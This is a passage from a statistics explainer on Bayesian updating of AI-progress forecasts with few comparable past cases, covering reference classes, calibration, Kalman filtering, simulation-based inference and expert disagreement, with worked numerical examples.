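# Bayesian updating of expert forecasts of AI progress when comparable past cases are few

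## What it means to update a forecast, and why few past cases make it hard

Bayesian updating is a way to revise a forecast as results come in. The forecaster first estimates how likely each possible outcome is, then works out how likely the results so far would be under each outcome, and shifts probability toward the outcomes that make those results most likely. The method is hard to apply to frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) because few comparable projects have finished and the experts who supply the starting estimates disagree.

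A developer might expect to finish its next model in twelve months, while outside experts expect it to take eighteen. Three months in, the team has completed a tenth of the planned work. At a steady pace, a twelve-month project would have completed a quarter by then and an eighteen-month project a sixth, so the work is going more slowly than either forecast implied. If the team continued at its current pace, the project would take thirty months, but few people would discard everything they believed beforehand because of one progress report.

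Bayes' rule governs how far to move. The prior is the probability distribution a forecaster holds before seeing the new data. The likelihood is how probable the observed data would be under each possible value of the unknown quantity, which in this case is the finishing date. The posterior is the distribution that results when the forecaster revises the prior in light of the data. Yudkowsky, So8res and Church (2016), in *Probability notation for Bayes' rule*, give the odds form for two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, and a piece of evidence e:

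P(H₁ | e) / P(H₂ | e) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(e | H₁) / P(e | H₂)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Suppose the forecaster thinks the experts' estimate of eighteen months is twice as likely to be right as the developer's estimate of twelve. The prior odds of twelve months against eighteen are then 1:2. Suppose also that a tenth or less of the work is done by month three in 10% of projects that take twelve months and 30% of those that take eighteen. If the forecaster sees that little progress at month three, the likelihood ratio is 1:3 and the posterior odds are 1:6, so the probability of twelve months falls from 33% to 14%.

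The forecaster left thirty months off the list in that calculation, so it had no probability, and no number of bad reports could have given it any. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, applies the same multiplication to a longer list of hypotheses. With prior odds of 1:2:1 for twelve, eighteen and thirty months, and likelihoods of 10%, 30% and 60%, the posterior odds are 1:6:6. The probability of thirty months rises from 25% to 46%, the same as that of the experts' date. Working models use a continuous range of dates and weight the starting estimate and the observations by how precise each is. The Kalman filter, a standard engineering algorithm, repeats that weighting with every new report.

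All the likelihoods above are invented. Real ones would have to come from records of where past projects stood after three months. Having few past cases therefore weakens the prior and also forces the forecaster to guess how much an early result should change the forecast.

### The inside view and the outside view

The developer presumably estimated twelve months by adding up the time for each remaining task. Forecasting from the details of the case at hand is called the inside view. The outside view starts instead from the record of a reference class, which is the set of past cases that the forecaster judges similar enough to supply a base rate.

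In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report written for the US Defense Department and published in 1979, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished "singular" information about the particular case from "distributional" information about outcomes in similar cases. They argued that people rely on singular information even when they have little of it, which makes their plans too optimistic. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but ten independent mishaps with a 5% chance each leave a 40% chance of at least one, and a planner who considers the steps one at a time has little sense of the combined risk. They thought that adding a margin for delays seldom fixes this, because the adjusted estimate stays too close to the original.

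Kahneman ran into the problem himself, as Flyvbjerg (2006) recounts in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel estimated that it would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He also rated his own team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

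Kahneman and Tversky proposed keeping the inside estimate but pulling it toward the class average by an amount that depends on how well such estimates have predicted outcomes. If an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books average 4,000, and the correlation between the editor's predictions and actual sales is 0.6, the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. With a correlation of zero, the editor should predict 4,000 for every book. They offered this method as a suggestion for better practice and said that nobody had evaluated it systematically.

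They also warned that distributional data, which is a kind of information, differs from a Bayesian prior, which is whatever the forecaster believed before the latest data arrived. The experts' eighteen-month forecast can serve as a prior even if it rests on hunches about this one developer and no past cases. Some forecasters build the prior from a reference class and then update it with evidence from the project. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues describe several such hybrids in *Reference class forecasting*, their 2025 review of 61 articles.

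Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar, turned the outside view into a routine for large projects. The forecaster picks a class of past projects broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project within it. In 2004 the UK Department for Transport adopted the routine for transport schemes. Its class for roads contained 172 completed projects, 80% of which had overrun their budgets by 32% or less. A planner willing to accept a 20% risk of overrun therefore had to raise a £100 million estimate to £132 million, while one willing to accept a 50% risk had to raise it to £115 million.

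Some researchers question the explanation of overruns behind these corrections. Cantarelli and colleagues found mixed evidence for optimism bias, with some studies reporting pessimism instead, and critics of Flyvbjerg attribute overruns to complexity and honest error.

### What makes a reference class thin

The most costly fifth of those 172 roads contains about 34 projects. The same fifth of a class of five AI projects would contain only one, so a single new case could change the estimate a lot. A reference class is thin when it has so few members, or such doubtful ones, that nobody knows its average and spread with any confidence.

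Sometimes few or no comparable cases exist. Cantarelli and colleagues say nuclear power stations are too rare for good statistics, and nobody has built a fusion plant, so analysts estimating the cost of fusion have had to use other projects of similar novelty and complexity. In other fields the cases exist but private companies don't share the figures, which is a familiar problem with AI developers. A forecaster can always get more cases by relaxing the criteria for comparability, but the forecast may then be less accurate. In a study of 52 projects that the review covers, matching on more characteristics made forecasts more accurate, but it also shrank the reference classes and made the results less reliable. Two forecasters can reasonably balance accuracy and reliability in different ways and arrive at different base rates.

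It is harder to quantify doubt about whether past cases are similar. Kahneman and Tversky regarded some problems as essentially unique, such as predicting the date of an effective cure for leukemia. Their partial remedy was to compare a different quantity. For example, the percentages by which developers overshot their budgets may be quite comparable across two technologies, even if the development costs themselves have nothing in common. For AI, that would mean asking how far developers miss their own announced dates, and other kinds of software projects might provide some evidence about this.

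Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) argue in *Uniqueness Bias* that managers who think their project is special fail to learn from others. As support, they cite a survey in which managers of 219 completed IT projects rated how unique their project was on a ten-point scale. Each extra point was associated with about five percentage points more cost overrun, though the ratings had no detectable relation to delay. The link with cost could have other explanations. The managers gave their ratings after the projects had ended, so those who had gone over budget had a motive to call the work unique, and real novelty could raise costs without any bias.

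Even work on Flyvbjerg's side of the argument accepts that the outside view has limits. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* concedes that a suitable reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technology, and that the outside view may miss outcomes that have no precedent. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) goes further, granting that the outside view is impossible for a truly unique project, but it maintains that such projects are rare. *The Uniqueness Trap* (Harvard Business Review, 2025) advises splitting a project with no analogue into components that have one. This might only partly work for a new AI model, because data centers have many precedents but a new training method may have none.

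Leaving out unfinished cases can also make a comparison class misleading. The IT study and the British road class included only completed projects. Had Kahneman's curriculum expert done the same, he would have reported seven to ten years and left out the 40% who never finished. Omitting projects still in progress also makes the average completion time too short. If five developers start together and only three have finished after eighteen months, the average for those three leaves out the two slowest. Selecting cases by the quality of their records can make a class look better than it is, too. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026), a study of large projects, includes only those with high-quality written records and cautions that projects in general may perform worse.

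### Three forecasts under one name

People who forecast "AI progress" may be forecasting any of three things, and an early result means something different for each.

One such forecast is of a particular project's cost and finishing date, as in the opening case. The early observations are the share of planned work completed, the money spent and the time elapsed. Their meaning depends on the plan. If the developer scheduled only a tenth of the work for the first three months, the project is exactly on time, and the likelihoods in the worked example are wrong.

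Forecasters can also track a measured capability over time. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research institute RAND, reports that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It has grown faster since. Every new model adds an observation, so forecasters learn quickly how performance on the test is changing. But developers may tune their models to a popular test without improving the broader ability behind it.

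The last is the arrival date of a milestone, such as AI that matches people at most kinds of work. These forecasts depend heavily on how the milestone is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for even odds was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues also distinguish when a capability first exists from when it is widely deployed and when it affects society. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right, as they point out.

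Until a milestone is reached, the only direct evidence about its timing is that it hasn't happened yet, which is weak evidence early on. Suppose the yearly chance of arrival is 10% under one hypothesis and 2% under another. A year without arrival has a probability of 0.90 under the first and 0.98 under the second, so the likelihood ratio is 0.92, and a forecaster who began at even odds ends with a 48% probability on the first. Forecasters therefore turn to proxies such as the time horizon, but must then estimate how the proxy relates to the milestone without past arrivals to check against.

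### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster says 80% on a hundred occasions, about eighty of the events should occur. Similarly, the true value should fall outside a 98% interval about 2% of the time. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky surveyed, it typically fell outside more than 25% of the time, and the error grew as people knew less about the subject. For example, people's ranges failed to include the distance from New Delhi to Peking more often than the nearly equal distance from London to Tel Aviv, even though they gave wider ranges for the less familiar pair. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature did well. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to repetition and prompt feedback, both of which are scarce for forecasters of frontier AI.

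The Brier score condenses a set of probability forecasts into one number. It takes its name from a US Weather Bureau meteorologist, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, and it is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who forecasts 80% five times and is right on four averages 0.16, while someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25 every time. If half the events occur, the second forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless, so studies often report both calibration and the Brier score.

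Neither measure is very informative for a single forecast. If the developer in the opening case finishes in twelve months, a forecaster who gave that a 14% chance scores 0.74, but nobody can tell from this score whether 14% was a bad estimate or a one-in-seven event happened. Telling the two apart takes many resolved forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of them among the main weaknesses of forecasting human-level AI.

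## How a starting estimate and early observations are combined

Suppose experts expect a project to run 20% over budget, but the first cost report, three months in, points to a 50% overrun. How far the forecast should move toward 50% depends on how wrong each figure could be. The experts may have been guessing, and an early cost report may be a poor guide to the final cost.

### A quantity that stays fixed

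The simplest model assumes that the project has one true overrun, which stays the same while the forecaster estimates it. It uses normal distributions (bell curves) for both the uncertainty in the prior and the error in the report. *Posterior mean* (Cook, 2026) gives the resulting formula, in which the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean μ₀ and the observation x, weighted by their precisions, τ₀ and τ. Precision is one divided by the variance (the standard deviation squared).

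μ_post = (μ₀τ₀ + xτ) / (τ₀ + τ)

If the experts' prior of 20% has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and the report's 50% has one of 30 points, the variances are 225 and 900. The prior is therefore four times as precise as the report and gets four fifths of the weight. The posterior mean is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26%.

Dave shows in *The Normal Model* that the precisions also add. Since 1/225 + 1/900 = 1/180, the posterior variance is 180 and the standard deviation is about 13 points. One report has moved the forecast six points but made it only slightly more certain. Each further report with an independent error adds another 1/900 to the precision. Four reports averaging 50% would bring the estimate to 35%, with a standard deviation of about 11 points, and sixteen would bring it to 44%, with a standard deviation of about 7.

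The updated estimate depends heavily on the forecaster's assumption that early reports have a standard deviation of 30 points. If early reports were twice as accurate, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the same report would move the estimate to 35%, and if they were half as accurate, it would move the estimate to 22%. Without records of past projects' early reports and final costs, choosing between 22% and 35% is mostly a matter of judgment.

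In the normal model, the posterior standard deviation doesn't depend on the value reported. A first report of 20%, exactly as the experts predicted, would leave it at 13 points, and so would a first report of 200%. Most people would reasonably be less sure after a report of 200%. Under this model, that report is more than five standard deviations from what the forecaster should have expected, so the model is probably wrong.

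One remedy for conflict between the prior and the data is a prior with heavier tails, which gives extreme values more probability than a bell curve does. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) discusses a common choice, the Student-t distribution. A Student-t prior has less influence on the posterior the more it conflicts with the data. A mixture prior, which divides its probability among rival estimates, can have a similar effect.

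### Successes and failures

Early evidence often comes as a count, such as how many of its announced dates a developer has met. For an unknown probability of success, the usual prior is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). After s successes and f failures, the posterior mean is:

p_post = (a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

The formula treats a and b just like observed successes and failures, so a beta prior is equivalent to a + b imagined trials, of which a succeeded. Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Synthetic Priors*, trace this reading to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1950 that every prior should make sense as the result of a hypothetical earlier experiment. In their example, a researcher thinks that about 10% of patients respond to a placebo and is as confident as if ten patients had already taken it. The prior is then a = 1 and b = 9.

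When experts supply the prior, it helps to record its weight in observations, because a percentage alone leaves out how firmly they hold it. For example, three experts might each give a developer a 30% chance of meeting any announced date, but hold that view with weights of one, ten and a hundred observations. If the developer then meets two dates in a row, their estimates rise to 77%, 42% and 31% respectively.

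When data are plentiful, the weight given to the prior has little effect on the estimates. Polson and Sokolov simulated a drug trial with 300 patients and gave the prior a weight of ten imagined patients at each of two doses. Compared with a flat prior, this changed the estimated response rates by at most 0.3 percentage points and narrowed the 95% intervals by 3–6%. But if a forecaster gives the prior a weight of ten imagined observations and has only two real ones, the prior supplies five sixths of the evidence.

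A normal prior can also be expressed as an equivalent number of observations. Neuenschwander and colleagues calculate this number by dividing the variance of a single observation by the variance of the prior. In the overrun example, this gives 900/225 = 4, so the experts' estimate carries as much weight as four early cost reports. The experts can then consider whether they trust their own judgment that much.

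For events that happen at some rate over time, the imagined evidence behind the prior is a period of observation. Cook's version uses a gamma distribution for the prior. A forecaster might expect two serious setbacks a year, as confidently as if they had already watched for one year. If they then see two in the first three months, the revised rate is (2 + 2)/(1 + 0.25) = 3.2 a year.

When real past cases replace the imagined observations, each counts as less than one observation. Neuenschwander and colleagues make this point about patients from earlier trials, who count for less because trials differ from one another in ways that nobody fully knows. The same applies to projects. If the final overruns in a reference class have a standard deviation of 15 points, even a thousand completed projects leave the next one's overrun uncertain by 15 points. In the example above, the whole class would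 carry as much weight as four early reports on the project itself.

### A quantity that moves

When the quantity being estimated is fixed, each new observation gets less weight than the one before. If the prior is worth four reports, the first report moves the estimate a fifth of the way toward the reported value, and the sixteenth moves it only a twentieth of the way. This is reasonable for a fixed final cost but less appropriate for the growth rate of an AI capability, which may rise or fall, making old readings gradually less relevant.

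A dynamic model allows for this. *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (Kalman, 1960) introduced the best-known method for fitting one, the Kalman filter, which engineers have used widely in navigation. *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter* (Welch and Bishop, 1995) describes the method as a cycle of two steps, predict and correct. *Probabilistic forecasting of project duration using Kalman filter and the earned value* (2010) adapts it to project schedules.

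In the predict step, the forecaster carries the current estimate forward to the time of the next reading and makes it less certain, since the quantity may have changed in the meantime. Process noise is the size of the random change that the model allows between readings. If the old estimate has variance P and the process noise has variance Q, the predicted value has variance P + Q. (A model with a known trend would also move the estimate itself.)

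In the correct step, the forecaster compares the new reading with the prediction and moves part of the way toward it. The gain, K, is the fraction of the gap to close. If the reading's error has variance R:

K = (P + Q) / (P + Q + R)

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

new variance = (1 − K) × (P + Q)

Suppose a forecaster estimates that an AI capability doubles 2.2 times a year, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The process noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The next reading is 3.3 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

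1. **Predict.** The estimate stays at 2.2, and its variance rises from 0.36 to 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40.
2. **Correct.** The gain is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.64), or about 0.38. The reading is 1.1 above the prediction, so the estimate rises by about 0.42, to 2.6 doublings a year. The new standard deviation is about 0.5.

The filter also weights the current estimate and each new observation by their precision, but it allows for change in the quantity being estimated. With zero process noise, it would give the same answers as the fixed model.

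The surprise of 1.1 has three possible causes: the old estimate may have been too low, the growth rate may have risen since, or the reading may be wrong. The filter divides the surprise among them in proportion to their variances of 0.36, 0.04 and 0.64. About 0.38 goes to the old estimate, 0.04 to a rise in the growth rate and 0.68 to error in the reading. The forecast therefore rises mostly because the forecaster now believes growth was already faster than estimated, and very little because growth has sped up since.

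A different assumption about process noise would change that division. The table shows the effect of a reading of 3.3 when it is the first reading, as above, and when it follows twenty readings that have left the estimate at 2.2.

| Standard deviation of process noise | Gain on first reading | Revised rate | Gain after twenty readings | Revised rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 2.60 | 0.04 | 2.25 |
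| 0.2 | 0.38 | 2.62 | 0.22 | 2.44 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 2.78 | 0.52 | 2.77 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 2.95 | 0.69 | 2.96 |

Setting the process noise to zero or 0.2 makes little difference on the first reading, because the forecaster's doubt about the starting estimate is much larger than either. After twenty readings, most of that doubt is gone, and process noise strongly affects how the forecaster responds to a surprising reading. With zero process noise, the forecaster treats the surprise as a fluke and stays near 2.2. With process noise of 1.0, the forecaster treats about half of the surprise as a real change of pace.

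Process noise is the hardest number to set. Welch and Bishop note that engineers can usually measure an instrument's error before using it, but can't directly observe the process they are trying to estimate. They often tune the settings for both process noise and measurement error until the filter performs well. Tuning requires more data than a forecaster with three progress reports has.

If the model is right, later readings should fall above and below its predictions with no pattern, so a long run on one side suggests that the pace has changed or something else is wrong. But three high readings in a row would happen by chance one time in eight.

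#### A surprising reading in early 2026

AI forecasters faced this problem when METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, compared with about 5 hours for a model released two and a half months earlier.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra calculated what trends from different periods would have predicted from a starting point of 5 hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 gave about 16 hours by the end of 2026, the trend since 2024 gave about 43, and the trend in 2025 alone gave 54. Cotra concluded that extrapolating from the latest year would have been better than extrapolating from all seven. Choosing how much history to use is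 a rough way of choosing process noise, because a filter with more process noise also gives old readings less weight.

The February reading was very noisy, though, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Going from about 5 hours to 12 in two and a half months is a rate of more than five doublings a year, but the wide interval gives that rate a standard deviation of roughly 4.5 doublings a year, even if the earlier model's score was exactly right. With the prior and process noise from the example above, the gain would be about 0.02, and the estimated growth rate would rise from 2.2 to just under 2.3 doublings a year. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

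Cotra moved much further than the filter would have, to a guess of over 100 hours by the end of the year, partly because of evidence outside the headline estimate. The model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, and AI agents elsewhere had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. The time horizon kept growing faster than the seven-year trend, so a filter that used only the headline estimate would probably have been slow to reflect the change, more because it left out most of the evidence than because of a fault in its arithmetic.

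Better measurement can also raise the gain. In January, METR (2026) expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and roughly doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. For the earlier model, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, which cuts the possible error on the high side almost in half when measured in doublings.

### Models without a formula

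The formulas above exist because normal, beta and gamma distributions are mathematically convenient, but many realistic models have no such formulas. A forecaster might think that a project consists of forty tasks, that some can't start until others finish, and that a failed test sends the team back to an earlier stage. A program to simulate such a project is easy to write, but there may be no practical way to calculate the probability that the project would be a tenth complete at month three.

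If the model has only a few unknowns, a forecaster can divide their possible values into a grid and apply Bayes' rule to every point. Cantor and Smart (2025), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, do this for project costs, where the unknowns are the average rate of spending per unit of progress and how much that rate varies. They turn three expert estimates of the final cost (best case, most likely and worst case) into a triangular prior. At each grid point, they multiply the prior probability by the likelihood of the cost reports. To forecast the final cost, they then draw thousands of random spending rates from the resulting distribution, multiply each by the share of work remaining and add the money already spent.

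In one invented example, the budget is 5 units and the prior gives a median final cost of 5.13. The first two reports show overspending, and the team then cuts back. With 90% of the work done, the model gives a 48% chance of meeting the budget. A triangular prior has hard limits, so no number of reports can move the average rate past the experts' worst case.

A grid becomes impractical with many unknowns, because each one multiplies the number of points. Simulation-based inference avoids this by using the simulator in place of a likelihood formula. The forecaster draws a set of parameters from the prior, runs the simulator with them, and repeats this many times. The forecaster then gives more weight to runs that resemble the real data. Four runs are enough to show the arithmetic, though a real analysis would use thousands. Suppose the actual project is 10% complete at month three, and the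 progress figure could be off by about five percentage points.

| Simulated finishing time | Simulated progress at month three | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 24% | 1% |
| 16 months | 17% | 16% |
| 20 months | 12% | 40% |
| 30 months | 9% | 43% |

Each run's weight comes from a bell curve centred on the actual progress, with a standard deviation of five points. The weighting raises the average finishing time from 19.5 months to 23.5. The run that finished in twelve months gets almost no weight, because by month three it had made far more progress than actually occurred.

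In the simplest version, the forecaster keeps every simulated run that falls within some tolerance of the data, without weighting the runs, and discards the rest. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) sets out this procedure step by step. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) explains that a smaller tolerance makes the posterior more accurate by excluding runs that fit poorly, but leaves fewer runs to work with. Matching also gets harder as the data become more detailed, because very few runs will resemble a real project in cost, progress and staffing all at once. Newer methods use every run by training a neural network on them to estimate the posterior directly.

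Deistler and colleagues illustrate the approach with a simulated ball that is thrown with a fixed force at an unknown angle and lands 13 meters away. The simulated throws that match this distance form two groups, one with low angles and one with high ones. The average of all the matching angles would be a bad estimate, because a ball thrown at an intermediate angle would have gone further. Slow early progress on a project could be similarly ambiguous. It might mean that the team is struggling, or that it has spent three months on preparation that will make the rest go quickly. The posterior would then have two peaks, and the forecaster should report both. Forecasters can apply the same procedure to simulations of AI development, such as the AI Futures Project's model.

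### Noise, bias and shared errors

All these methods assume that the likelihood correctly models how the observations come about. If it doesn't, more data may only make the forecaster confident in a wrong answer. Kelly and colleagues explain that the posterior then tends to settle on whichever value makes the model fit the data most closely, even though no value is right. Suppose a capability grows by 2.2 doublings a year during ten readings and by 3.3 during the next ten, but the forecaster's model assumes constant growth. With a vague prior and the same measurement error as before, the estimate would be about 2.75 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 0.18. That matches neither actual rate, and the current rate is three standard deviations above it.

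A simulator can be wrong in the same way. If every run assumes steady growth, even the best-matching runs will fit poorly, and the forecaster can't tell this from the weights alone. Kelly and colleagues recommend simulating new data from the posterior and checking whether it reproduces the main features of the real data. In this example, the simulated growth rates would not jump halfway through as the real ones do, which should alert the forecaster.

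The methods also require an estimate of how noisy the observations are. Cantor and Smart try to estimate the noise from the reports by treating it as another unknown. In their example, the first two reports happened to be similar, and the most probable noise level fell to zero. A third report that differed from them raised it again. A forecaster who had stopped after two reports would have been badly overconfident, so the noise is hard to estimate from a handful of reports.

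Lastly, the errors must be independent, or the model must describe how they are related. Suppose that the earlier project with a predicted overrun of 20% produces sixteen cost reports that average 50%. If their errors are independent, the estimate rises to 44%, with a standard deviation of 7 points. If the reports also share an error with a standard deviation of 20 points, perhaps because the accountants use the same flawed method each time, the estimate rises to only 30%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Even an unlimited number of reports averaging 50% couldn't raise it past 31%, because adding reports doesn't reduce an error that they all share.

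Observations in progress data often share errors. Cantor and Smart calculate each spending rate from all the money spent and all the work done since the start, so each report includes the data from earlier ones. They acknowledge that the observations may not be independent, and partly for that reason they choose a different bell-shaped curve, the logistic distribution. But they still update on each report as if it were new evidence, and changing the curve doesn't correct for the overlap.

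The time horizon has a similar problem. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others. If those estimates are too high on average, every model that can do long tasks will appear more capable than it is. Older models could rarely do such tasks, so their scores would hardly change, and the error could make progress appear to accelerate.

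## What the mathematics says when experts disagree and past cases are few

Bayesians usually answer the complaint that priors are subjective by saying that enough data will make them irrelevant. A well-known theorem supports the claim that two forecasters who keep seeing the same evidence should end up agreeing wherever they started, but it assumes an unlimited supply of data. Someone forecasting a frontier AI project may have three progress reports and a handful of past cases.

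### When opinions merge

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the theorem in 1962. According to Parmigiani's summary of it in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (2012), rational people will agree once they share enough data, so long as they aren't too opinionated.

A forecaster is "too opinionated" here if they rule out an event that another forecaster thinks possible. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains that if neither of two forecasters does this, their probabilities for all future events converge as data accumulate, however much they disagreed at first. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and testing opinions*, prove that the condition that neither rules out what the other thinks possible is close to being necessary as well as sufficient.

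In an exercise from the lecture, one forecaster thinks a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, and another is sure that it is below one half. If the true chance is 70%, the first forecaster will eventually learn this, but the second has already ruled it out, so their beliefs move further apart with more flips. Likewise, if an expert is certain that an AI milestone is at least twenty years away, updating on evidence can never lead them to expect it sooner.

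The theorem also doesn't establish how quickly people come to agree. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a textbook, measures the remaining disagreement by the largest difference between the probabilities that two people give to any one event. This gap is 0 if they agree on everything and 1 if they disagree completely. QuantEcon simulates a skeptic, who starts as if they had seen one head in nine flips, and an optimist, who starts as if they had seen eight. The coin lands heads 65% of the time. The gap between their beliefs about the coin's bias begins at 0.99 and is still 0.23 after 600 flips, though by then their predictions for the next flip differ by only about one percentage point. Halving the gap takes roughly four times as many flips.

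Agreement takes even longer if one person considered the truth almost impossible. In 80 further runs, each with a coin drawn at random from the skeptic's prior, the average gap after 2,000 flips was 0.30. The slowest runs had coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, which the optimist had thought extremely unlikely. For a forecaster with only a few observations, giving the truth a tiny probability is nearly as bad as ruling it out.

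Disagreement can also grow before it shrinks. The lecture gives an example with five possible outcomes in which the first observation raises the expected gap from 0.20 to at least 0.23, and the second removes the gap. So two forecasters of AI progress can disagree more after an early result even if both have updated correctly.

### Two experts who disagree by eight years

Suppose one expert expects a project to take 2 years and another expects 10, each with a standard deviation of 2 years. Progress reports arrive every quarter, and each gives an estimate of the total duration with a standard deviation of 4 years. (A normal curve gives the first expert a 16% chance that the project ends before it starts. A working model would use the logarithm of time, but plain years keep the arithmetic simple.)

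Each prior has a variance of 4 and each reading has a variance of 16, so each prior carries as much weight as four readings. After n readings with an average of x̄, the first expert expects (4 × 2 + n × x̄)/(4 + n) years and the second expects (4 × 10 + n × x̄)/(4 + n). The difference between them doesn't depend on the readings at all:

gap = 32 / (4 + n) years

The gap narrows to one year after 28 independent readings, or seven years of quarterly reports. After two years, when the first expert thought the project would end, the experts have eight reports and still differ by 2.7 years. Missing that date would also be evidence against the first expert, but this simple model leaves that out.

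A gap of one year can still be a serious disagreement. If the 28 readings average six years, the experts expect 5.5 and 6.5 years, each with a standard deviation of 0.7 years. The first expert gives the project a 76% chance of finishing within six years, and the second gives it 24%. They would need about a thousand readings to agree to within ten percentage points on the chance of finishing within any given time.

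Much of this slowness comes from the experts' confidence. If each had given a standard deviation of 4 years, each prior would carry the same weight as one reading. The gap after n readings would then be 8/(1 + n) years, so seven readings would reduce it to one year. If the standard deviations they actually gave were right and their errors were independent, the experts would differ by eight years or more only about one time in 200. Their disagreement is therefore evidence that at least one of them is overconfident, and a forecaster who combines their estimates should probably widen both standard deviations before looking at any data.

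All this assumes that the readings have independent errors. Suppose they also share an unknown bias with a standard deviation of 2 years, perhaps because the developer always underestimates, or always overestimates, how long the final round of testing will take. The table compares the two cases.

| Readings | Gap with independent errors | Gap with a shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 years | 8.0 years |
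| 4 | 4.0 years | 5.3 years |
| 12 | 2.0 years | 4.6 years |
| 28 | 1.0 year | 4.3 years |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.0 years |

If the reports share a bias, the gap between the two experts' estimates never falls below four years. Suppose an unlimited number of reports averaged six years. Two explanations would fit the data perfectly: the first expert would conclude that the project will take four years and that the reports are two years too pessimistic, while the second would conclude that it will take eight and that the reports are two years too optimistic.

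This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins, whose theorem is about future observations. The two experts agree that the next reports will average six years but disagree about the finishing date, which nobody observes until the project ends.

In this example a small bias does little harm. If the bias had a standard deviation of six months, it would leave a permanent gap of about half a year. But Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement Under Bayesian Learning*, prove that this isn't true in general. Whatever model two people use for how the evidence arises, they can be very slightly unsure about it in ways that leave them substantially apart forever. Forecasters of AI are more than slightly unsure how benchmark scores or progress reports relate to the outcomes they care about, so they shouldn't count on more of the same data to settle their disagreements.

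### What a thin class costs

A forecaster can estimate the bias by comparing the early reports from completed projects with their finishing dates. Suppose three projects finished 2, 5 and 11 months later than their early reports implied. The average delay is 6 months and the sample standard deviation is 4.6. With hundreds of past cases and the same average and spread, the forecaster could be 80% confident that the next project will finish between 0 and 12 months later than its early reports imply. With only three cases, the 80% interval runs from 4 months early to 16 months late.

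The standard formula for such a prediction interval, if the cases come from a normal distribution, is:

x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here x̄ is the average of the n past cases and s is their standard deviation. The square root allows for error in the average. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and allows for error in the standard deviation. The table gives the width on each side of the average, in sample standard deviations.

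| Past cases | 80% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Very many | 1.28 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 2.37 |
| 6 | 1.59 | 2.78 |
| 3 | 2.18 | 4.97 |
| 2 | 3.77 | 15.56 |

Six cases are much better than three, and two are almost useless. With three cases, most of the interval's extra width comes from not knowing the spread. Three cases that happen to fall close together give a small standard deviation, and the forecaster can't tell whether projects are that predictable. A forecaster who ignored this and used 1.28 standard deviations with three cases would claim an 80% interval but capture the next outcome only 62% of the time.

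The problem is worse in the tails. Going from very many cases to three makes the 80% interval 1.7 times as wide and the 95% interval 2.5 times as wide. With so few cases, a forecaster may still get a usable estimate of what will probably happen, but can learn very little about a disaster with a one-in-forty chance.

Even these intervals may be too narrow. Delays often have a long upper tail, which a normal curve misses. The formula also assumes that the next project resembles the past ones as closely as they resemble each other, and this is usually doubtful for a frontier AI model.

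### Borrowing from several doubtful classes

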